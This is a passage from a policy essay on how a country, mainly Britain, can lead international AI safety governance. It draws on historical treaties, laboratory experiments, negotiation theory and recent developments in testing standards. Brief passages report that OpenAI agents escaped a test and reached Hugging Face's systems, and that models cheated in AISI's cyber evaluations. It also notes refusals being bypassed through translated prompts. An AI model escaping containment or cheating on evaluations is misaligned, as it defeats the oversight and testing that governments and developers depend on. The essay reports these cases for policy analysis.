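In Hoel's analysis, acting first has worse results when the countries go on to negotiate. A country that has committed itself has less to offer in exchange for the others' cuts, and total emissions can end up higher than if it had waited. *A Good Opening*, which models cuts by the rich countries of the OECD, finds that moderate targets reduce emissions elsewhere because clean technology spreads. But with a target of halving emissions by 2050, cheaper fossil fuels have a stronger effect than the spread of technology, since countries outside the group buy the oil and coal that its members no longer want.

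How much of this applies to AI depends on the rule. Testing fits Hoel's model quite well, because a government that can read AISI's results for free has less reason to pay for its own institute. That may be no great loss if the second institute would only have repeated the first one's tests. Withholding an AI model resembles the trade in fossil fuels, since customers go to a rival, who then has more to gain from releasing something similar. Hoel's model doesn't fit test formats at all, because each country that adopts a format makes it more useful to the next. If the leader slows development, it is hard to say whether a rival would slow down or speed up. A rival racing out of fear might slow down too, while one racing to win would see a chance to get ahead.

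### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested leading by example in the laboratory, mostly on students playing for modest sums. They usually use a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. In some groups all players choose at once, while in others one player chooses first and the rest see that choice before making their own.

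In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (2007), Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested whether followers copy a leader out of fairness or because they think the leader knows something they don't. They paired players and gave each one unit to keep or contribute. Every unit contributed paid both players 0, 0.75 or 1.5, with equal probability. In some pairs, only the leader knew which value applied.

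A follower who doesn't know the value should keep the unit, which is worth 1 if kept and would return 0.75 on average if contributed. But a leader who knows that the value is 0 will not contribute, so a follower who sees a contribution can infer that the value is 0.75 or 1.5. The average is now 1.125, so the follower should contribute too. The leader can foresee this and should contribute even when the value is only 0.75, since two contributions bring the leader 1.5. Potters and his colleagues found that going first raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the value, but made no difference to the totals when both players knew it. In their experiment, then, the leader's example worked by conveying information, and fairness did not seem to add much.

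Other experiments have found that going first raises contributions even when the leader knows nothing the others don't. Werner Güth, Vittoria Levati, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden, also in 2007, used groups of four in which every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gained. Contributions were higher when one member went first, and much higher when that member could also exclude someone from the group. Groups with leaders earned more, but only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when the choice was left to them.

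Leading by example alone tends to have a modest effect. In a 2003 experiment by Moxnes and van der Heijden, designed with pollution in mind, players could profit from an investment that harmed the rest of the group. Followers invested about 13 per cent less in it when a leader had set a good example. Michael Eichenseer's 2023 review, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, covers some studies that find a leader helps and others that find no gain.

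States differ from students in ways that mostly work against the leader. A government answers to voters and industries, and has years to reconsider. Greaker and colleagues cite two experiments in which groups gave less than individuals did, but also one in which the most generous member tended to decide the group's offer, so we can't assume that groups are always less generous. They also note that a group in a laboratory is very different from a country with a parliament.

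The finding about private information probably carries over best, because even a selfish government would have a reason to follow. It also suits frontier AI, where developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. If a developer gives up a profitable release after testing a model, a government has better evidence of danger than a speech would provide. The evidence is weaker if the developer might have had another reason, such as a shortage of computing power. The findings on exclusion and the best-known case of a national law that became a treaty both suggest that an example needs to be backed by a sanction.

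### How an American bribery law became a treaty

After the Watergate scandal, American investigators looking into illegal political donations found that companies had also been bribing foreign officials. More than 400 firms admitted to questionable payments totaling over $300 million. In December 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business and required companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts.

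For two decades almost no other country followed. The United States sought an agreement at the United Nations in the late 1970s and failed. Several European governments even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. This is close to what Hoel's model predicts, since European firms could win the contracts that American firms lost by refusing to pay bribes.

American companies did change their position. At first they complained about the law and tried to weaken it. In 1988 Congress relaxed some of its provisions, but also told the president to seek an agreement among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies whose firms were the main competitors. From then on American exporters clearly stood to benefit if the talks succeeded, because they already bore the cost of the rule and had nothing to lose if their competitors bore it too.

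The talks began in 1989. In 1994 the OECD's members adopted a non-binding recommendation that each of them deter foreign bribery, and in 1996 they agreed to reconsider the tax deductions. By then corruption scandals in several European countries had made the old position embarrassing to defend. In December 1997 the OECD's members and a few other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliges each party to make foreign bribery a crime. It came into force in February 1999 and now has more than 40 parties, which examine one another's laws and enforcement in a working group.

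Many of these countries passed the laws but did little to enforce them. The United States went beyond setting an example by applying its own law to foreign companies. The law already covered those with shares listed in New York, and in 1998 Congress extended it to those that took any step towards a bribe on American soil. In 2008 the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million, and paid about as much again in Germany.

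Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found in *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011) that a country was about 20 times as likely to enforce its own foreign-bribery law once the United States had pursued one of its companies. The true effect could be smaller, because American prosecutors may have gone after companies from countries that were already close to acting. But an effect that large would be hard to explain entirely this way. Local prosecutors had an obvious motive to act, because fines imposed in the United States went to the American treasury instead of their own.

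The United States has since stopped fully supporting the convention it led. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the 1977 law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint prosecutors' taskforce during the pause, and the Justice Department resumed investigations in June under narrower guidelines. The other countries might have relaxed enforcement too if they had only been imitating the United States, but by 2025 they had their own laws and prosecutors, and a treaty.

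The case supports acting first, but it also suggests that acting first works slowly and is not enough by itself. The convention came twenty years after the law, and serious enforcement took another decade. The United States could also punish foreign companies because they needed its capital markets. A middle-sized country that passed a strict AI law could expect its own developers to lobby for equal rules abroad, but would find it much harder to fine foreign developers.

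### Safety policies among AI developers

AI developers have followed the same process, but faster and with less secure results. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drew on ideas from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set capability thresholds, described tests for whether a model had reached them, and promised stronger protection if it had. By 2025 METR listed a dozen companies with similar policies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

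Anthropic's example was one of several influences on other companies' safety policies. The British government had asked the leading developers to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit in late 2023, and the Seoul commitments then obliged others to write one. The companies were also hiring from the same small group of researchers. Anthropic probably had more influence on the form of the policies than on whether companies adopted them.

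The policy's design was easy to copy, but its promise to pause was hard to keep, and Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company no longer undertook to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the promise with roadmaps for safety work and published reports on risk.

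The reason was competition. A developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers, and the world may be no safer if less careful rivals carry on. This argument is reasonable and nearly the same as Hoel's. But the old promise was the part of the policy that demanded the most of the company, so outsiders could judge from it how seriously Anthropic took the danger. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic went from pusher to conditional pusher, prepared to stop if it could do so without losing too much. Competitors that had not made so firm a promise had one less reason to consider it.

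If all developers pause at once, none has to go first, but someone has to bring them together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major developer paused in response.

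In September 2026 Amodei tried combining the two approaches. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay, but a report that month by ANI, an Indian news agency, includes no such promise from him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

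Altman's pledge is as clear a case as any in the field of one company following another, since it came soon after Anthropic's and referred to it. But it concerned the least demanding of the three steps, and neither company pledged to slow down alone. This is what one would expect if both saw the pace of development as a prisoners' dilemma and outside evaluators as an acceptable burden.

The idea has since reached a government. Burnham told MPs in November that the independent experts in his proposal could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with such principles. Burnham answered that his proposals came partly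 from conversations with the companies. If Byrne is right about the redactions, evaluators may gain access to the labs and still be unable to tell the public what they found. A government that takes up the idea would need to decide who controls publication, which a voluntary pledge leaves to the company.

### From promises to state laws

American states have turned some of these practices into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as building on California's framework. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

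This looks like leadership in two stages. Developers worked out a practice, which showed lawmakers that it was feasible. California then made it compulsory, which gave New York a text to adapt. Developers that already had a policy also lost little by supporting a rule that would bind competitors without one. But the California law leaves most of a framework's content to the developer, which may change the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons, so the law would probably not have prevented Anthropic's revision. The states require developers to have a policy and obey it, though developers can still change the thresholds in response to the market.

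A US state also cannot conclude a treaty, and the federal government has been trying to restrain state regulation of AI. The federal government's own contribution is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as Forbes reported in *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*. Because the companies signed together, none had to go first and risk losing business to the others. That may be why Meta could join two weeks after Zuckerberg had played down the need for a slowdown, since auditors and board committees do not slow AI development very much. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. It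 also gives foreign governments little to copy, although a government that wanted to require external audits could now cite the main American developers' acceptance of them in principle.

### Britain's decision to wait

Britain, by contrast, has chosen to seek international agreement before passing its own law, and the government has set no timetable for an AI bill, as Business Quarter reported. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. Britain has also been slow to join other countries' initiatives. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported in September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory requirements before release.

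Britain has reasons to wait before legislating. Its market is small, so a strict law might persuade developers to launch their models there last and do little for safety elsewhere. A law written now could also commit the country to tests that the rest of the G20 rejects, and it would give away a concession that Britain might have traded. Even without a new law, Britain already makes one kind of first move through AISI, whose work lowers other countries' costs. In the worked example, lowering those costs did more good than extra effort.

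But without a British law, other governments can't learn from Britain whether compulsory incident reports are workable for frontier developers, or what they cost. British companies will have no reason to lobby for the same rule in Washington or Tokyo. Burnham will be asking others to accept duties that British developers do not have, and Hoel's warning about relaxing applies least to such duties, because one country's incident reports do not make another's unnecessary. The timing is also awkward, because the G20 summit at which he hopes for agreement is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he has himself said waiting until then would be too slow.

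Britain could pass a law with two parts. Reporting duties and outside checks would take effect at once, since they are fairly cheap and useful even if no other country follows. Release thresholds would take effect only when named countries adopt equivalent ones. The EU tried something similar on climate in 2007, when it promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It judged the other countries' offers inadequate and never raised the target to 30 per cent. The conditional offer did not persuade other countries to do more, but the EU had already put the 20 per cent target into law.

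## Supplying the science and the draft text

A government unwilling to legislate first can still provide intellectual leadership by supplying the knowledge and wording that others use. Britain is better equipped for this than for any other kind of leadership because AISI has been testing frontier models for three years.

An actor can influence others by naming the problem. In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the new name reflects a greater interest in rigorous methods than in institutional safety frameworks. It probably also made it easier for the United States to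 stay, since the Trump administration had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name in 2025. But a network devoted to measurement has less reason to discuss what governments should do about a bad result.

A leader can also supply a unit for comparing harms. The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, weighted each chemical by the harm it did. CFC-113, a solvent, counted for 0.8 and the most common refrigerant counted for 1, so a country could use ten more tonnes of the solvent if it used eight fewer of the refrigerant. This helped Japan accept a limit on the total, because its electronics industry relied on the solvent. Nobody has yet found a unit that would let governments trade one AI risk against another.

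Knowledge also spreads through people. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test such claims and what policy should achieve. In 1989 he published a study of the Mediterranean Action Plan, which the region's governments had adopted in 1975 although several were in conflict. Algeria at first saw pollution control as a concern of rich countries. The UN Environment Programme then paid for laboratory equipment and training, and marine scientists who took part gained influence in their own governments. Haas found that Algeria and Egypt later adopted stronger policies, while countries where the scientists had less access to power did less. But a government that had already decided to clean up its coast might have promoted its marine scientists as a result, so the experts may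 deserve only part of the credit.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is doing something similar with its testing tools. In June 2026 it released an Engineering Playbook, which it says other organisations can use as a model for "building their own AISI". Officials who learn to test models with British software will probably see its formats and assumptions as normal by the time they negotiate.

A wider expert community already includes researchers in China. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report that followed a meeting of researchers in Singapore in May. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western scientists to warn about AI; Xue Lan and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They took part as individuals. Xue has advised the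 Chinese government on AI, so the group has some access to power in Beijing, and in Haas's account such access matters most.

### Why an early draft tends to survive

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why people who need to agree often settle on whatever stands out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an answer that each person chooses because they expect the other to choose it too.

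Focal points also matter when interests conflict. In Schelling's example, a bystander steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, but even the drivers who have to wait obey, because without directions they would wait longer. Whoever writes the first complete draft of an agreement can guide the other parties in much the same way, including those who would prefer different terms.

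Suppose five governments need a common text and only one has finished a draft. Each values its own draft at 10, anyone else's at 7 and no agreement at 0. A government that insists on starting again has a one-in-five chance of getting its own text and otherwise gets somebody else's, so it can expect 10 × 1/5 + 7 × 4/5 = 7.6, compared with 7 for accepting the existing draft. If starting again carries even an 8 per cent risk that the talks collapse, its expected value falls just below 7 and the government does better to accept.

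Governments have much less reason to keep a bad draft. If the existing text were worth only 3 to that government, it would start again unless the risk of collapse were above about 60 per cent. A draft therefore has to be workable as well as early, and before publishing it, its author should find out what others cannot accept.

The UK government produced an early text on AI before the Bletchley summit in 2023. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out nine practices for developers, including capability thresholds, outside testing and protection against model theft. Companies could choose which to adopt, and most of the practices have since appeared in their policies. Companies were already discussing several of them, which made the text easy to accept but makes its influence harder to isolate.

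### When governments agree on the facts

Science has much less influence when governments accept the findings but disagree about who should pay. Governments approve line by line the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, so they can hardly dispute the contents afterwards. But at the 2024 climate summit in Baku, developing countries sought $1.3 trillion a year in finance, and richer countries agreed only to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Better climate science could not have closed that gap. Similarly, engineers could not tell the radio negotiators Krasner described who should get the best frequencies.

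This problem could arise quite soon with AI safety standards. Governments might all accept a test as accurate and still disagree about who should fund the testers, or whether a company whose model fails should bear all the cost of delay. A country with no frontier developers loses little from a strict threshold, while the United States could lose a great deal. An intellectual leader then needs something to offer in exchange for agreement, or a partner that has it.

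### How American laboratory rules spread without a treaty

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people from more than a dozen countries, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions.

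The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory under negative air pressure, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Experiments required higher levels the more dangerous the DNA might be, and the guidelines ruled out some experiments. They were binding only on researchers with NIH funding.

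Britain wrote its own version almost at once. A working party under Robert Williams set out four containment categories in August 1976, and the government set up an advisory group to review experiments. By the end of the decade, most countries with active laboratories, including Canada, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, had rules that drew on the American text, the British one or both.

No treaty was necessary because most of the people involved already had reasons to comply. A laboratory's precautions protected its own staff and neighbours first. Many of the scientists advising governments had been at Asilomar or knew people who had, and public funders could make the rules a condition of their grants. Adapting an existing text also saved a ministry a year or two of drafting. This was mostly a coordination problem, with a small temptation to cut corners.

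That temptation grew as the techniques acquired commercial value. Evidence that the risks were smaller than feared gave the NIH good grounds to relax its guidelines from 1979. But British scientists argued that they would fall behind if Britain stayed stricter than the United States, and the historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), attributes much of the loosening in both countries to competition. The guidelines also failed to stop the Soviet Union from using the same techniques in a secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed.

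Conditions are less favourable for frontier AI than they were for 1970s biology. The leading developers are companies that do not depend on public grants, and they were competing for customers before anyone wrote guidelines. The closest parallel in AI is probably precautions that protect the developer itself, such as keeping test agents off the open internet.

### Two scientific panels

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Bengio chairs it and AISI coordinates it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers controlled the content. The report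 makes no policy recommendations. The United States did not back the second edition, according to *Time*.

The report influenced law most clearly in California. A group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom drew on it in their June 2025 study of frontier AI policy, and the legislature cited the group's recommendations in the transparency act it passed that autumn. In Europe, the report's influence is hard to separate from Bengio's own, because he chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. This fits Haas's account, in which experts carry knowledge into government themselves.

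The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members, no more than two from any one country, serve as individuals and write an annual assessment that must not prescribe policy. The secretary-general proposed the members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

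The UN panel can claim to represent far more countries than the Bletchley report, but it has had less time to shape policy texts. Its findings go to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in May 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that the panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention that would begin with comparable tests and incident reports. The proposal is consistent with the panel's warning, but the incident alone could have prompted the proposal.

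### AISI's letter and its missing standards

AISI works most closely with the British prime minister. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, when he appeared before a committee of MPs. According to The Straits Times, the directors told him that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to the committee to explain why he wanted an agreement.

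The letter clearly gave Burnham authority at home, but other governments may want evidence they can check, and its four pages leave little room for that. Officials in Washington or Beijing would probably learn more from test results that their own experts could reproduce.

AISI depends on others to produce such results, because it sees models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In the autumn of 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI had disclosed in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's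 Gemini 4 Argon, but he acknowledged that a country reliant on someone else's technology cannot assume such access is permanent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British policy. A statute would give AISI more leverage over companies that do business in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from blocking those companies from sharing their models.

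The government also expected AISI to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026, IBTimes UK reported. AISI had listed no such document among its publications by 25 November. On 3 December, Narayan was still speaking of standards that Britain would develop with India and other countries, according to ANI. Nobody outside the process can yet say what the standards will require.

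The best guide to the Miami proposals is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026). In it, AISI argued that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind. It promised to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The proposals will therefore probably be voluntary and cover controls during development as well as tests before release.

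There is demand for a text. In November six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Those standards do not exist yet, so the signatories will need someone to supply a draft.

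Britain may not be first to supply a draft text on incidents. In October, American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their limits during training or testing. Under these practices, developers would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By Schelling's reasoning, this text has a good chance of becoming the focal point on incidents, because it already exists and comes from the country where most of the developers are. Britain would probably do better to build on it than to offer a rival.

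Building on it would also suit American policy. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. A technical standard requires no new body, so Britain could propose one without asking the United States to reverse its position.

### From a laboratory test to a shared standard

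Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack began as a laboratory method and has partly become a shared standard. In the simplest version, testers ask the model multiple-choice questions about computer security. In harder versions, the model works as an agent, using software tools on its own to break into a practice system or complete a long attack on a simulated network. The score is the share of questions or tasks it gets right.

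The test began to have consequences when companies set thresholds for cyberattacks, among other dangers, in their safety policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. Government institutes then tried testing models together. In one exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity and 40 tasks for agents. The network also translated questions into ten languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

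After meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members published a list of practices they agreed on, which NIST, the American standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. By July 2026 they had turned the list into a first guidance document, NAAIMES (2026), which advises testers to keep versions of their code, record the exact model, settings, prompts and scoring method, and check detailed results for errors. Members shared the drafting of related advice. Canada, for instance, wrote about what information evaluators should share.

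The agreement covers the easier tests. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, excludes, among other things, agentic tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human novice. These are the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger. A government could adopt the shared method for multiple-choice questions on hacking today, but it would have to choose its own method for testing whether a model can actually hack.

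Testers have good reasons for leaving agentic tests until later. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that giving agents more computing power changed their measured capability, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is about 65 per cent. With a 50 per cent threshold, a laboratory that allows one attempt could pass the model, while one that allows ten would fail it.

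A standard for agentic tests would have to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and how to handle cheating. A national standards body could then propose it to ISO and IEC, or a legislature could write it into law sooner. Either way, the text would need regular revision, because a computing budget that is ample for today's models may be too small for next year's.

### Whether firms write the rules for themselves

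Companies have already written much of the material that a standard would draw on. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published more than a dozen papers on subjects such as risk thresholds, biosafety tests and outside assessments. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI developer might likewise favour tests that its models already pass, or paperwork that a smaller rival cannot afford.

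OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation (2026) gives some support to this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it as one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer. But the proposal specified preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, in far more detail than measurement methods or threshold definitions. Preemption would immediately free the company from state rules, while precise thresholds could constrain it. A more generous explanation is that thresholds are harder to write. The forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) described the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature.

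Developers and their supporters reply that nobody else understands the systems well enough to write workable rules. They have a point, since only a developer can see how it trained a model and how its staff use it. But the companies also control how much outsiders can learn. The redactions that Byrne raised with Burnham appear to come from a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help competitors. The concern may be genuine, but readers of the report cannot check it. Governments also know things that companies do not, especially about the weapons programmes and hacking groups that a dangerous model might assist.

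Banking regulators have tried relying on the industry's knowledge. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans, which determined how much capital they had to hold. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that did this and found that the models systematically underestimated how many loans would default. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the true risk. In 2017 regulators responded by requiring that the risk figure for a bank using its own models be at least 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives.

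A similar arrangement could work for AI. Developers would contribute their methods and could run additional tests, but a public body would choose a minimum set of tasks, keep some of them secret and check a sample of the results by rerunning the tests. AISI has the expertise to do this, but it can currently do so only for models that developers agree to give it.

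## Choosing the forum, setting the agenda and chairing the talks

AISI's draft standards will make no progress unless governments meet to discuss them, and whoever runs that meeting can do a lot to advance or block them. Agenda-setting leadership consists mostly of convening and running such meetings. It appeals to countries with more diplomatic skill than market power, although the most successful recent example in AI is American and aimed to discourage new rules.

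### Why governments let one party run the talks

Governments guard their freedom to decide, yet they let a chair control procedure in almost every negotiation. Tallberg (2006) argues in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* that they do so because talks without a chair tend to go wrong in predictable ways.

Talks decided by majority vote can cycle between proposals without settling on one. Suppose three governments must choose between three drafts, covering incident reports, testing and release thresholds. A prefers reports, then testing, then thresholds. B prefers testing, then thresholds, then reports. C prefers thresholds, then reports, then testing. Reports beat testing by two votes to one, testing beats thresholds, and thresholds beat reports, so a majority always wants to replace the current draft with another. A chair can end this by holding one vote between two of the drafts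 and a second between the winner and the third. But this also lets the chair choose the result, because the draft held back for the second vote always wins.

Negotiators also hide what they would accept, since a government that reveals its limit invites the others to push it to that limit. If everyone does this, talks can collapse even though a deal was available. Governments therefore often tell the chair their real limits in private and expect the chair to write a compromise. Finally, a group of governments needs someone to represent it to outsiders, which in AI would include the companies whose models a standard covers.

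### What the chair can do with this position

For example, three countries might be negotiating how many hours developers get to report a serious incident. Country A would accept any deadline from 24 to 72 hours, B from 48 to 120, and C from 36 to 96. In public, A insists on at most 40 hours and B on at least 90, so agreement looks impossible. A chair who has spoken to all three privately knows that they would all accept any deadline from 48 to 72 hours.

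Everyone gains when the chair proposes such a figure, but the chair chooses which one. A chair who wants fast reports will write 48 into the draft, and one who wants to spare developers will write 72. Tallberg expects chairs to favour their own preferences in this way whenever they can. Chairs also decide when to meet, who speaks and how to summarise what was agreed, and they often have a secretariat that knows the subject and the rules better than most delegations.

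The voting rule limits which outcomes a chair can steer towards. Suppose a fourth country, D, will accept nothing shorter than 70 hours. If all four must agree, the chair can choose only between 70 and 72. If three votes are enough, the chair can choose anything from 48 to 96. The G20 works by consensus, so Britain will have little discretion as chair in 2027 if even one member is reluctant.

How governments choose the chair also matters. If they elect one, they can pick a country with moderate or weak views on the subject. The G20 instead rotates its presidency, and Tallberg thinks members tolerate some self-interest from a rotating chair because each expects a turn. However, the next chair may drop the subject.

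Tallberg's article is theoretical, and he tested the argument separately in a book that deals mainly with the EU. He also sets out a rival view, in which chairs have influence because others consider them fair, and lose it when they favour themselves. Two climate summits fit this view quite well. At Copenhagen in 2009, a draft that the Danish hosts had discussed with a few governments leaked on the second day. Developing countries protested that it favoured the rich, and the conference merely took note of an accord that a small group of leaders had written. At Cancún a year later, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, promised that there was no hidden text and kept her meetings open. She then declared a consensus over the objection of Bolivia, the only country still opposed, and delegates applauded. Mexico had the easier job, because governments feared that a second failure would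 end the talks, but the Danes probably could not have made the same ruling without losing the other delegates' support.

### Decisions for whoever runs the talks

The leader chooses the forum first, because its membership and voting rule constrain everything that follows. A forum in which a determined opponent has a veto is unlikely to produce much. Leaving that forum means leaving out the opponent, so the leader has to judge whether an agreement among the others would be worth having.

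The leader then needs a question that governments can answer, such as "Within how many hours must a developer report that it has lost control of a model?" Delegates can answer that with a number, whereas they will give speeches if asked "How can we make AI safe?" Working from a single draft keeps them on the question. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators showed Egypt and Israel one text, asked each side only for criticisms, and went through some 23 drafts in 13 days.

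Starting with easy issues usually helps, because early agreements give delegates a reason to stay. But issues that governments might trade against each other have to remain open at the same time. If governments settle incident reports in March and test methods in October, a country that gave way in March can no longer use that concession to win one in October.

A deadline forces ministers to decide, and announcing it publicly makes delay embarrassing. But a deadline can backfire if the host needs a deal more than its opponents do, because they can wait until the last night and demand concessions. Before the meeting ends, the host should have settled who runs the next one and what governments must report to it.

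### How Canada took the landmine talks out of Geneva

Canada made nearly all these decisions well in its campaign for a treaty against anti-personnel mines. In May 1996, governments reviewing a weapons convention in Geneva tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them, because they worked by consensus and several military powers wanted to keep the weapon. The obvious alternative forum, the Conference on Disarmament, also required consensus, and mostly the same countries opposed a ban there.

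That October, Canada invited governments to Ottawa to discuss a ban. Only those that supported a declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully. Fifty took part on those terms, and another 24 sent observers. On the last day the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had warned a few people, including leading campaigners, but most delegations had no idea, and some were furious.

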